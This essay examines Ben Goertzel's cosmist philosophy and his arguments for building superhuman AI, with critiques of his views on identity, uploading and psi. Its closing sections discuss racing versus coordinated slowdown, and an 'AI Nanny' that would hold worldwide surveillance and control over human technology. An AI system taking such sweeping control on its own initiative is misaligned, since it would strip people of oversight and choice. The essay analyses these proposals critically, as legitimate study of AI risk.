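# Ben Goertzel's cosmism and his optimism about superintelligence

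## Ben Goertzel, his blogs and the book A Cosmist Manifesto

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and computer scientist who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason at least as broadly as a human. He also writes popular philosophy. His book *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) sets out what he calls cosmism, a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He has argued there and on his blogs that people should build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly all domains.

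Goertzel is optimistic about superintelligence even though he thinks it is near and could be dangerous. In the 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he and Liron Shapira, a podcast host who expects AI to end badly, mostly agreed on the early questions. Goertzel expects human-level AGI around 2029, though he allows for anything from 2027 to 2032, and machines well beyond human level six to twelve months later. He accepted that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but added that a much weaker system could too if somebody connected it to US military weapons. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he called the question not very useful and picked π percent because pi is a nice number. Shapira then offered him an imaginary dial that would speed up or slow down every AI research group alike, and Goertzel said he would speed them up.

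Some of Goertzel's reasons for optimism about superintelligence are claims about AI and politics. He thinks humanity may destroy itself by other means without AGI's help, he expects AGI to cure ageing and end scarcity, and he believes his own group can build it before the big companies do. But he also has an older outlook, which he wrote down long before ChatGPT or Claude existed, that the growth of minds beyond their human form is good and worth working for. It is not obvious how much of his optimism depends on that outlook. His career doesn't make this easier to tell, since he has both written philosophy about AGI and had a stake in building it.

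### The researcher and his blogs

According to Goertzel's curriculum vitae, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989, taught in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and in 1997 became chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company where he managed more than eighty scientists and engineers. He then ran Novamente, a consulting firm where he also designed AGI systems. In 2008 he founded OpenCog, an open-source software platform for AGI, and in 2017 SingularityNET, a blockchain network on which AI programs can work together without a central owner. He was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics for several years and, according to his website, led the software team behind its humanoid robot Sophia.

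Goertzel did much to establish AGI as a separate field. He told Shapira that his 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence* made the term widely known. He organised an AGI workshop in 2006 and founded the conference series that followed in 2008. He regards large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, as a valuable part of an AGI but not its centre. His current framework, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve.

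When the *Manifesto* came out, Goertzel was a board member and former chairman of Humanity+, previously called the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits. He had also been director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI, which had sponsored some of his early AGI work and which he thanks in the book's preface. The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes faster than people can follow. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group most closely associated with the argument that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. In October of the same year, Goertzel published a post attacking what he called the institute's "Scary Idea".

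That post appeared on *The Multiverse According to Ben*, his general blog. He posted a rough draft of the book chapter by chapter on a separate site, the Cosmist Manifesto blog, where readers commented on it. Since 2022 he has also written for the Substack newsletter *Eurykosmotron*. His posts there include "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto" (November 2023) and "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong" (October 2025), a reply to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

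### How he wrote the book

In mid-2009 Goertzel began writing a few pages of notes on what advanced technology would mean for mind and reality. Over a few eighteen-hour days they grew into a series of blog posts. He first meant to cover only particular topics, such as superhuman AI, the future of society, and uploading (moving a human mind from the brain into another medium, such as a computer). He found he could not discuss these coherently without an underlying philosophy, so he added one. He had held many of the ideas for decades, but he added the philosophy only after choosing the topics, even though the later chapters can seem to follow from the earlier ones.

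In a comment on *What Is Cosmism?*, Goertzel's draft of the opening chapter, Paul Hughes complained that technological transhumanists offer artistic and spiritual people little besides sterile virtual paradises. Goertzel replied that the complaint had led him to add chapters on art and on the ecosystem. The futurist writer Giulio Prisco wrote in *Book Review* (2010) that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies had republished many chapters online before the book came out from Humanity+ Press, the imprint of Goertzel's own organisation.

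Goertzel deliberately left references out of *A Cosmist Manifesto*. He had written around a hundred journal papers and wanted to write something simpler. He warns that many of the ideas are not original, and that the thinkers he names are not necessarily the ones he owes most. His models are Nietzsche, Schopenhauer, Plato and Lao Tzu, writers who gave an overall view of life. As a result, a reader learns what Goertzel believes about the future but often not why. For example, he refers readers to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Damien Broderick's *The Spike* for the claim that minds will soon outgrow the human brain, instead of arguing for it at length.

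Goertzel uses "cosmism" to mean a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos "in its inner, outer and social aspects". He defines a practical philosophy as a world-view and a set of values joined to concrete guidance for living. Cosmists pursue joy, growth and freedom for themselves and for all beings (later in the book he speaks of choice instead of freedom). They keep trying to understand the universe from many perspectives and treat every belief as open to revision. He warns that neither science nor mathematics can prove such a philosophy correct, so people have to decide for themselves whether to adopt it. He thinks it quite possible that a sufficiently advanced mind would find cosmism about as silly as every other human philosophy.

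The warning applies to only part of the book. People can choose whether to value growth, but whether machines will soon pass human intelligence, and how they would treat people if they did, are questions of fact. Goertzel's case for adopting cosmism now relies on such facts, because he argues that the prevailing philosophies are "deeply incompatible with the changes that are coming". He says that cosmism would be interesting even without those changes, but somebody who doubts that they are coming has less reason to switch.

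### The Russian cosmists

Goertzel adopted the word "cosmism" for lack of a better one. "Transhumanism" and "posthumanism" felt wrong to him because they put humanity at the centre. His two-page history of the word consists largely of two quotations from Wikipedia. One is about Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the provincial schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of space rockets. According to the quotation, he believed that colonising space would perfect the human race and make it immortal, and he put forward the ideas of an "animated atom" and a "radiant mankind".

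The description is sound as far as it goes. Hagemeister (2021) explains in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* that Tsiolkovsky thought all matter was alive. In his view, an atom sleeps in inorganic matter, feels in an animal and becomes conscious in a highly developed brain. Goertzel too accepts panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form of awareness. Tsiolkovsky also expected a perfected humanity to fill the universe, lose its bodies and turn into a kind of radiation.

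The dates are less reliable. Goertzel traces the word to the Russian cosmists of the mid-1800s, when Tsiolkovsky was at most a small child. The book's back cover, which Bookshare reproduces, credits Tsiolkovsky and others with introducing it around 1900. Scholars place the idea of a Russian cosmist school much later. Hagemeister dates the emergence of "so-called" Russian cosmism to the 1970s. According to *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, participants in the Tsiolkovsky memorial readings first identified the group in the late 1960s. Tsiolkovsky called himself a "biocosmist", so the vocabulary is partly his, but later admirers grouped the thinkers into a school.

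Goertzel's history also omits Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), who is usually considered the founder of cosmism. Mikhail Epstein treats him as the founder in Filosofia's *Cosmism* (2021). Fedorov was a Christian thinker who held that humanity's common task was to defeat death and resurrect its ancestors by technology. He wanted to colonise space because the resurrected generations would need somewhere to live. A commenter on Goertzel's blog mentioned Fedorov, and *A Cosmist Manifesto* does predict that science will one day bring back the dead.

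The larger omission concerns Tsiolkovsky's ethics. He believed that every atom seeks happiness, and concluded from this that the universe should contain no suffering. A perfected humanity therefore had the task of eliminating beings that suffer or cause suffering. He counted all animals, most plants, and humans he judged physically or morally defective among them. Hagemeister quotes him comparing this to a gardener destroying weeds. Goertzel proposes nothing of the kind, and he counts choice among his main values and compassion among his principles. But Tsiolkovsky reached his conclusion as a panpsychist who wanted bliss throughout the cosmos, so those two commitments evidently settle little about how advanced minds should treat other beings.

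Goertzel ends his history by saying that everyone who has used the word "cosmism" is "pushing in the same general direction". That is doubtful even for the cosmists who have died, and it is wrong about some living ones. The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* describes the Izborsky Club, a Russian group whose president edits a far-right newspaper. Its writers reject a purely scientific faith in improving human beings and use cosmism as the basis for "technocratic traditionalism", a union of modern technology with religious conservatism. Adopting the word was also not a very good way to escape human-centred thinking. The Filosofia entry suggests "anthropocosmism" as the apt name for the movement, since Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky cared so much about humans bending nature to their plans.

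### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Goertzel's other quotation from Wikipedia concerns Hugo de Garis, a fellow AI researcher and a friend. De Garis divides people into Cosmists, who want to build machines far more intelligent than humans and see them colonise the universe, and Terrans, who want humans to remain the dominant species on Earth. In the quoted passage, Cosmists regard the fate of one species on one planet as insignificant next to the fate of the known universe. Goertzel calls this generally harmonious with his own usage, "though not precisely identical", but does not say where the difference lies, which is an awkward omission. One reader of the blog, responding to the April 2010 draft, asked whether a cosmist would see any loss in the deaths of billions of people if machine minds of equal number and quality replaced them.

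Goertzel disputes de Garis's forecast that the two camps will probably fight a third world war. He discusses it in a late chapter, "We Versus Us", where he answers early readers who found the book a hippyish daydream in a world full of people with bombs. He half accepts Kurzweil's retort that such a war would be short because the side in favour of technology would have far better weapons. Terrorist groups from low-technology cultures, he agrees, do seem to struggle with advanced arms. But he adds that the opponents of technology might ally with a skilled splinter group, so he cannot rule out violence between people who want growth into the cosmos and people who want to preserve the traditional boundaries of humanity.

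Goertzel expects the dilemma to become obsolete. He uses the phrase "obsoleting the dilemma" for changing technology or perspective so that a hard choice no longer arises. He admits that the way there "might not entirely be pretty", and remarks that the early mammals surely struggled too while they were replacing the old order. In his view, the conflict is never really us against them, because both camps express the same human nature.

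This answer to de Garis reflects Goertzel's temperament more than it makes an argument. He describes no process by which the quarrel would dissolve, and the comparison with mammals is an odd way to reassure the Terrans, because they correspond to the dinosaurs.

### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

The book has a list of ten forecasts near the front. Prisco drafted it as a mini-manifesto for the Order of Cosmic Engineers' mailing list, and Goertzel edited and slightly extended it. The first forecast is that humans will merge with technology, some staying human with far more options and others growing into new forms of intelligence. The list also forecasts sentient AI and uploading, which will give an indefinite lifespan to anyone who chooses to leave biology behind.

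The later predictions are much larger in scale. Humans and their successors will roam the stars, merge with other species, build virtual worlds that can support sentient life, and learn to engineer spacetime. This "future magic" will achieve most of what religions have promised, including the resurrection of the dead. Intelligent life will become the main factor in the evolution of the cosmos. Scarcity will shrink until wealth, growth and experience are available to every mind that wants them. New ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom. All these changes will "fundamentally improve" the experience of humans and of the minds they create. The list includes only one danger, that the creation of new minds might run amok and exhaust the resources of the cosmos, along with the prediction that new systems of self-regulation will help.

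Prisco explained in a note that "will" expresses an intention, not an inevitability. Cosmists want these things, feel "confident that we can do it", and mean to try as hard as they can. This reading suits uploading and starships, which people can at least try to build. It suits the promise of improvement less well, because people can intend a change but can't ensure that it turns out well. Prisco's confidence is also a forecast, not just an intention. Goertzel returns to this sense of "will" near the end of the book, where he treats optimism partly as a method, arguing that people who truly want something and believe it possible quite often find ways to make it happen.

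### Cosmism among the futurisms

Much of the list would also fit transhumanism, and Goertzel leaves the differences between futurist movements to "future sociologists with too much time on their hands". He still gives reasons for a separate name. He finds transhumanism too broad to supply one coherent world-view, and its adherents focus on nearer prospects such as smart drugs and artificial organs. They need not take any position on panpsychism or a universal mind, which are both part of the understanding he wants cosmism to build. He finds singularitarianism too narrow because it centres on a single hypothetical event, the Singularity, and he thinks most of his points would hold if technology transformed minds gradually instead.

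Goertzel wants cosmism to have a middling level of detail. A full version would answer the big questions about as well as human intelligence allows and leave the small ones to individual cosmists, without "dictating specific near-term positions like a political platform". A view on whether governments should slow or pause the building of AGI in a given decade is a near-term position of this kind, so by Goertzel's description a person could accept all of cosmism and still favour a pause.

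## What cosmism values and what it says about changing the human mind

Goertzel begins his account of cosmism with the question of what the world consists of, and suggests treating it as patterns. He builds on this to discuss minds, selves and happiness, and then the values he thinks should guide people once technology lets them alter their own brains. He rarely argues for a step at length, and some of the later steps need more support than the earlier ones provide.

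### Patterns, awareness and the self

Goertzel defines a pattern as a "representation as something simpler". For example, "01, fifty times" is a pattern in a string of a hundred digits that alternates between 0 and 1, because it represents the string and is simpler. But somebody has to judge what is simpler, so he denies that patterns are objective. Minds that find different things simple will see different patterns in the same surroundings, and he thinks this is largely what makes them different minds. He later gave a more exact version in *Euryphysics* (2017), in which P is a pattern in S for an observer O if P represents S to O and O finds P simpler than S. "Represents" here means little more than association, in that O tends to attend to P when attending to S.

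Goertzel had already described self and reality as belief systems in *Chaotic Logic* (1994), where he also suggested that the world consists of pattern. In the *Manifesto* he says only that patterns are often a useful way to model the world. He also assumes that patterns tend to continue, which the American philosopher Charles Peirce called "the tendency to take habits". He agrees with David Hume that no number of past sunrises can prove this, but he thinks a mind could not work without assuming it.

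Goertzel treats awareness as raw being, which everything has apart from its relationships. Patterns are a kind of relationship, so he does not consider awareness a pattern. People, rocks and equations all have awareness in this sense, but their patterns differ, and a person contains far more complex networks of patterns than a rock does. Reflective consciousness, the kind people have when they deliberate, is the form awareness takes in one part of the human mind. It combines a small number of ideas in nearly every possible way, which it can do only by shutting out the rest of the mind.

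His case for this panpsychism is thin. He says it is the only view of awareness without complex contradictions, and is obvious to anyone in the right state of consciousness. He doesn't list the contradictions, and panpsychists have their own well-known difficulty explaining how many tiny awarenesses could add up to one mind. He was a little more careful in the book than in *Some Cosmist Principles* (2010), an early version of one chapter, where he wrote that the universe as a whole is probably aware "as a result" of panpsychism. He was right to drop those words, because a whole need not share the properties of its parts.

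Goertzel defines a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system, and an intelligent system as a set of patterns that can work together to achieve complex goals. These include implicit goals, which an observer would infer from what the system does. At Webmind, for example, he believed he was pursuing money and advanced AI about equally, but in hindsight his actions looked more like 70% AI and 30% money.

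For Goertzel, the self is one habitual pattern within the mind. His own is the inner image of "Ben Goertzel" that he uses to guide his actions and organise his memories. People take this image for the whole mind, and he thinks they greatly overestimate how closely the two match. The self also extends beyond the body. He says ten years on a desert island would erase much of his self, because part of it lies in other people and in the places he shares with them.

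### Joy and compassion

Goertzel's account of happiness comes from Paulhan, a psychologist who wrote about a century earlier that happiness is "the feeling of increasing order". Goertzel calls joy the feeling of increasing unity, which a mind has when experience supplies the patterns it expects or hopes for. Woe is the feeling of decreasing unity. He says joy can be partial, and gives the example of crack cocaine, which brings a brief rush of unity but only by shutting down many important parts of the mind. Because joy comes from an increase in unity, it fades when nothing changes. Lottery winners, for example, are mostly no happier in the long run than other people.

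Panpsychism does not show that a machine could feel joy. If everything is aware, then a computer is aware, but so is a rock. Goertzel treats joy as a complex network of patterns that grows up around raw pleasure, so a machine would need the right patterns, and those patterns would have to feel good. His examples suggest that a pattern can be present without the feeling that usually accompanies it. Some people with neurological disorders recognise a sensation as pain but it does not hurt them, and some depressed people are happy without enjoying it. He says that people fully experience joy when its abstract structure connects with the brain's emotional centres. A machine would presumably need something that served the same function.

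Goertzel claims that any intelligent system with limited computing resources is bound to feel some joy and woe, but he gives no argument for it. Increasing order can't be enough for joy by itself, because water gains order when it freezes, and few people would say that freezing water feels joy. Goertzel might accept that it does, since he calls joy and woe very generic patterns that are not specific to any organism. But then joy would be so common that it would be hard to see why anyone should work to spread it.

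He explains compassion in the same terms. If Jim has lost his wife and Bob sympathises, the pattern of losing one's wife exists in both men. When the two instances interact, unity increases and some joy follows. This is a strange thing to say about grief, although he allows that joy can contain pain.

Goertzel thinks people should open themselves to others as far as they can while still functioning, and says he has met very few people anywhere near that limit. He does not want them to maximise compassion, because a mind that united all its patterns with everyone else's would cease to be an individual. He gives the example of Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who goes mad from feeling for people whose needs conflict. Uniting all minds in this way would give the cosmos as a whole a huge burst of joy, but perhaps only one, because nothing separate would be left to unite.

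He later uses the same reasoning to explain why evil exists. He suggests that all pain comes from separateness, but that without separateness there could be no love. This explains at most why there is some pain, not why there is torture, which is one of the evils he set out to explain.

### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel's three main values are joy, growth and choice. He has already defined joy. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, and it requires some continuity, so wiping out a forest to build a city would not count as growth merely because the city was new. Choice means minds decide for themselves. He does not believe in free will as people usually imagine it, because brain research suggests unconscious processes often settle a decision before a person feels they have made it. He replaces it with "natural autonomy", an idea from Henrik Walter's *The Neurophilosophy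 of Free Will*. On this view, people own an action if they might have acted differently in very similar circumstances, can understand why they did it, and identify with it.

Goertzel says joy and growth could exist in a universe without separate minds, but choice requires individuals to do the choosing. So choice is the value that protects a person who would rather not merge with anything larger.

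He does not rank the three, and he opens his chapter on what goals people should have by telling readers not to expect an answer from cosmism. In private matters he tends to favor choice. For example, he thinks some people will spend their lives on repetitive pleasures in simulated worlds. He considers a life of pure play a poor one because it never leads to much growth, but he does not propose to stop anybody. That approach fails when one person's choices leave someone else worse off. Taxing people to feed and educate poor children restricts their freedom, but leaving the children hungry is uncompassionate, and he admits that cosmist philosophy doesn't settle the matter.

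Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist sympathetic to cosmism, agrees with the Ten Cosmist Convictions that new ethical systems will keep emerging. But in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010) suggests that there may be deeper principles, concerned with the persistence and distribution of power, that are as constant as the laws of physics. Such principles might decide between joy and choice, although Cannon does not work them out. Goertzel has no fixed principle to appeal to, because he treats every belief as open to revision.

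### Obsoleting the dilemma

Goertzel would rather make such dilemmas obsolete than decide them. His clearest example is meat. He thinks it is wrong to kill animals for a tastier dinner, but when he tried a vegetarian diet, he lacked energy until he ate fish. He does not know how much cruelty to fish his energy is worth. If factories could grow steaks and fish fillets from cloned cells, nobody would need to answer that question. Similarly, better contraception, or a safe way to remove an early embryo and raise it in a laboratory, would make the dispute over abortion much less important.

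This is good advice for inventors but less helpful to people who have to act before the invention arrives, because the animals are dying now. Goertzel's discussion of charity illustrates the problem. He does not give even 10% of his income to starving children. He puts this down partly to selfishness and partly to the value of his own work, and says he is never quite sure that he is right. He is sure, however, that technology should end scarcity, which would remove the choice. That may well be true, but he still has to decide what to give this year.

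Goertzel accepts that solving one dilemma often creates another. Cannon similarly expects new scarcities to appear amid abundance, and warns that complacency will never be justified. Technology can also create new dilemmas, such as those raised by uploading.

### Is an uploaded person the same person?

Goertzel's father led the Student League for the Abolition of Mortality in the early 1960s. Goertzel himself calls work on life extension one of the most important things anyone can do, though he thinks forcing immortality on people would be nearly as bad as forcing death on them. Drugs, stem cells or tiny repair machines might keep the body going, or people might upload their minds, and either way they would have time to change a great deal.

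Goertzel imagines living for a billion years and changing by 1% each year. He doesn't say what the percentage measures. If each year replaced a random 1% of whatever was there, the share of the original left after *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about half after 69 years and about 1% after 458.

Goertzel's test for survival requires that the mind change smoothly and incrementally, and that the self feel at each stage that it is preserving itself. The person in the example can pass this test every year, because each year's mind has 99% in common with the last. Since the test compares a mind only with its immediate predecessor, the person can still pass in year 458, when almost nothing of the original mind is left.

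A critic of pattern theories of identity would object here that if a person is a pattern and the pattern has gone, the person seems to have gone too, however gently it happened. Goertzel could reply that an unbroken process matters more than any particular pattern, and that something similar happens when a baby becomes an adult. But his argument for uploading depends on the pattern staying the same. He says an uploaded Bob Jones would be the same mind as Bob in the sense that Bob at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob at 4:14, because the computer would contain the same patterns.

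Copies raise a further problem. If a clinic uploads Bob and leaves his body alive, both Bobs have his patterns and feel continuous with him, but they are now two people. The Bob still in his original body would take little comfort from hearing that he could safely die. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book, raises the same question of whether a digital version should count as the same person as the biological original. Goertzel is untroubled by copies. He imagines placing one mind in many different bodies or machines, so that its stream of awareness divides into several, and asks "why not?"

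Goertzel is more cautious about sudden change. He prefers to transfer the brain one neuron at a time. He considers reconstructing a person from their writings and videos an inferior kind of uploading because it replaces old patterns instead of letting them grow. He says that a technology that instantly made a mind what it would have been after ten years of studying mathematics would also fail his continuity test, and that it seems more like "killing yourself and replacing yourself with a superior ...".

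Yet the new mathematician might well remember the ten years of study and feel continuous with the old self. If Goertzel is right to call this a death, then that feeling is little evidence that the old self survived, and survival depends almost entirely on the change being gradual. He has another reason to distrust the feeling, since he thinks the self is habitually wrong about the mind it belongs to.

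The requirement of continuity limits how fast a mind can improve. Goertzel imagines one group of people who abandon it and quickly become amazingly advanced, and another who keep it and advance more slowly. His values conflict in this case, because continuity is part of growth but also slows it down. He would let each mind decide, and hopes somebody will find a way to avoid the choice. By his own test, however, people who choose the fast route would not survive the change.

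Even gradual enhancement may change a person's values in ways they didn't expect. Goertzel thinks a mind can acquire new ultimate goals as it becomes more intelligent, including goals its earlier self could not have understood. Someone might therefore enhance their mind for the sake of joy, growth and choice and end up caring about none of them. Goertzel seems relaxed about this. Early in the book, he remarks that if a later version of him still exists, it may not regard itself as the same person as the Ben Goertzel of 2010.

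He worries more about the body, because a human mind inside an ordinary computer might quickly drift into something that is not human at all. He suggests giving it a new body with the important features of the old one, but without the rapid decay. Cannon also values the body for religious reasons, since Mormons regard having one as a step towards godhood. Cannon prefers to call a mind that no longer depends on its old body "enhanced" rather than "uploaded", because such a mind need not give up any power over its present body.

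### Meditation, drugs and mindplexes

Some people try to get beyond the ordinary self with meditation or psychedelic drugs. Goertzel takes both seriously but considers them crude, because neither frees anyone from the basic design of the human brain. He also notices that enlightened people have rarely done deep scientific or mathematical work. Perhaps keeping the mind in that state uses up most of its resources. A better-designed mind might manage both, or meditate with one part while another did something else.

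Another route is to join minds. Devices that link brains to computers could let people share thoughts and feelings directly, and eventually connect humans and AI systems into a "global brain". If the global brain were reflectively conscious and its members remained so too, it would be what Goertzel calls a mindplex, a mind that is reflectively conscious on more than one level. A mindplex would provide some of the unity he values while keeping the individuals that choice requires. Nobody knows whether a mindplex is possible, and Goertzel says that people know little about how one would behave. Montes and Goertzel later returned to the idea in *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, where they considered what might constitute a global brain.

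### Psi, the eurycosm and *The Consciousness Explosion*

Goertzel's openness to unusual experiences extends to psi, meaning telepathy, precognition and similar powers. He once put the odds that psi is real at 50-50. After reading Damien Broderick's *Outside the Gates of Science* and looking into the studies it cites, he moved to 90-10 in favour. This shift implies that he thought the evidence was nine times more likely if psi exists than if it does not. The same evidence would leave someone who started at one in a thousand still below 1%. His confidence therefore depends heavily on his starting estimate, which was far higher than most scientists' would be. He remained interested in the subject, and his website's list of *Books* includes *The Evidence for Psi*, a collection of thirteen research reports.

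It also led him to a larger theory. In *incipit eurycosmos* (2016), the first post on a new blog, Goertzel introduced the "eurycosm", or wider world, a reality that includes the physical universe and goes beyond it. He wanted the idea to explain psi and apparent cases of reincarnation and survival after death. He warned readers to expect highly speculative brainstorming, and in *testing eurycosmic theory* (2016) he conceded that the ideas were still too vague to test rigorously.

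Goertzel kept much of the *Manifesto* in the fuller version he published in 2017, including the ideas that patterns are simpler representations, that everything has raw awareness, and that patterns tend to continue. But he became bolder about the last idea. In 2010 he had said it was unclear whether patterns could spread between distant places by non-physical means, a notion he took from the biologist Rupert Sheldrake. By 2017 he had built it into his principles and used it to explain why identical twins might sense events in each other's lives. He admitted that appealing to hidden connections outside space and time "explains too much", because people evidently don't have access to every other place and moment.

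The new theory makes it less certain that uploading would preserve a person. Goertzel now held that each human mind has a counterpart outside the physical universe that sometimes influences it. If so, a perfect copy of Bob's brain might leave out part of Bob. Goertzel could answer that similar patterns attract each other, so the copy would connect to the same counterpart, but his argument in the *Manifesto* had not needed that assumption.

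In *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel and Montes (2024) describe the coming Singularity as an "Experiential Singularity" as well as a technological one. They say that people will have to raise their levels of compassion, ethics and consciousness rapidly for humanity to prosper. In the *Manifesto*, Goertzel had relied more on technology to improve people's behaviour. He expected abundance to give them less to fight over, and he proposed modifying their brains if they kept fighting anyway.

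## The book's case for building superhuman AI

Goertzel thinks superhuman AI matters more than any other foreseeable technology, so he spends most of his working hours on it. In 2010 he thought it might arrive within a few decades, possibly within one. He planned to teach a young AI much as people teach a child, in virtual worlds and in robots, and let it keep developing past the adult human level.

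He never sets out the case for building such a system in one place. Across four short chapters it runs roughly as follows:

1. New minds have value of their own, so helping them come into existence is good, just as helping other people is good.
2. Superhuman minds would experience more joy and growth than humans can. Most people will eventually choose to become such minds, and the rest should be free to stay human.
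3. Growth always carries risk, because it leads into the unknown. People should manage the risk intelligently and not avoid growth out of fear.
4. Many groups, some of them military, are already developing powerful technologies without coordination, so holding back also has a cost.

He concludes, "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!" The next sentence attaches a condition, "Design it with proper values in mind".

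The argument depends on its first premise more than it seems to. Goertzel grants that narrow AI, which does particular tasks without general intelligence, could probably serve people fairly well. So if AI were only for solving human problems, people might not need to build anything superhuman. He answers that life is not just about oneself, and compares creating new minds to helping other humans. But a couple who neglect their two children have failed them, while they would fail nobody by deciding against a third. Even if more happy minds would make the universe better, that is a weak reason to endanger people who already exist.

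Goertzel also states the second premise too confidently. He says flatly that superhuman AIs will feel more joy than people do, yet he warns in the same chapter that nobody can know what superhuman AI will mean for humanity and that it is dangerous to imagine nonhuman minds as human ones.

### The cautious passages

The book's case for building superhuman AI is more cautious than its "Bring it on!" suggests. In the chapter "Building 'Gods'", Goertzel takes up Arthur C. Clarke's suggestion that humanity's role may be to create God instead of worshipping him. By a god he means a superhumanly intelligent, powerful and benevolent entity. It might solve human problems or invite people into its own mind, but they could no more predict its behaviour than a cockroach could predict an election. He says nobody thoroughly understands the risks and benefits, and probably nobody ever will. In his view,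 people need to study the question much more before they know whether building a god is the best thing to do, and when. Cosmism advocates putting serious resources and enthusiasm into exploring the idea, not "jumping rashly into such an enterprise". A person could accept this argument for research without wanting anyone to start building.

He also acknowledges that superhuman AI may turn out badly for people. His gut feeling is that a guarantee of permanent human well-being after the Singularity would be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it more feasible to nearly guarantee a peaceful "controlled ascent" for humans who want to grow beyond humanity gradually. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) likewise doubted that any method could guarantee friendly AGI, but they saw alternatives to both throttling development and plunging ahead recklessly.

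The book makes its most important concession in its chapter on politics, where Goertzel offers the broad principle that society should allow advanced technologies "except in cases of extreme danger". He does not define extreme danger or say whether superhuman AI qualifies. But he believes that the wrong use of advanced technology could annihilate the species, and it is hard to think of a more extreme danger. A cosmist could therefore cite the book in favour of restricting AI. To counter this, Goertzel would need to show that restricting AI is more dangerous than allowing it, and only his fourth premise could support that claim.

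### Would it help to hurry?

Goertzel sees a strong argument, "though not unassailable", for moving rapidly towards beneficial uses of powerful technologies before somebody else reaches destructive ones. His reason is that many of the groups developing these technologies want to help one set of humans dominate another. He says it would almost surely make sense to handle them very differently in a peaceful, well-organised world where a benevolent "Central Committee of Technology" decided what to develop and how fast.

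Whether haste helps depends on how much care it costs, which he doesn't estimate. Here is an invented example; none of the figures are Goertzel's. Suppose a careful group has a 0.3 chance of building superhuman AI first if it works slowly and a 0.6 chance if it hurries. If anyone else comes first, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5. If the careful group comes first after working slowly, the probability is only 0.1. The total risk when it works slowly is then

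0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38.

If it hurries, and haste raises the risk from its own AI to *r*, the total is 0.6*r* + 0.4 × 0.5.

| Risk from the careful group's own AI if it hurries | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 |

So hurrying makes the world safer even if it doubles the group's own risk, but makes things worse if it more than triples that risk. The calculation also assumes that the rivals don't react. If they hurry too, and the danger from their AI rises to 0.7, the total risk is 0.40 even if the careful group's own risk is only 0.2.

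If everyone agreed to slow down, the danger from the rivals might fall to 0.2, with the careful group's chance of coming first still at 0.3. The total danger would then fall to 0.17, far lower than the group could achieve by hurrying. Goertzel's imaginary committee could bring about this sort of result. His argument may help a single group decide what to do when no agreement is available, but it is not a reason to stop seeking one. Most groups in a race will also think of themselves as the careful one.

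### From AI babysitter to AI nanny

Goertzel also raises an extreme version of this argument, that humans may be too ethically unreliable to be trusted with the technologies they are inventing, and may need benevolent AGIs to manage the development for them before they destroy themselves. He asks, "Do we need an AI babysitter?" and leaves the question open.

A year later, Goertzel (2011) leaned towards yes in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, which described an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to block any technology that threatened its mission. It would have strong inhibitions against doing things that most people would oppose, changing its own goals, or rapidly becoming more intelligent. Within 200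 years it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime, people could work out how to bring about a good Singularity.

He based the proposal on four empirical premises and a value judgement. The premises are that halting technological progress is impracticable, that progress lets small groups do ever more damage, that people will find it increasingly hard to monitor those groups, and that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity. The value judgement is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable.

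Goertzel is known for opposing attempts to slow AI down, but the nanny would itself delay superintelligence, for up to two centuries. In 2011 he doubted that humans could enforce a delay themselves. If the United States stopped developing AI, he wrote, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He had earlier been less keen on the idea of a nanny. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, contrasted an "AI Big Brother", which would keep the peace and stop people inventing dangerous technologies, with an "AI Buddha", which would improve itself without limit. The nanny is roughly a temporary version of Big Brother, but at the time he tentatively preferred the Buddha.

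Goertzel didn't enjoy proposing the nanny. He called it odious, but he thought government was odious too and just as necessary. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after switching it on.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more damaging objection. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for superhuman AI that reliably stays benevolent. Goertzel thought the really hard problem was keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrote itself, and the nanny would hardly rewrite itself. That is a fair distinction, but somebody still has to give the nanny the right goals. He admitted this was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His partial remedy was to make the nanny open to the possibility that it had misunderstood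 its goals, though he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

The AI nanny would not end the race either, because somebody would have to finish building it before a rival finished something worse. One reader of the essay thought the nanny would come too late for this reason.

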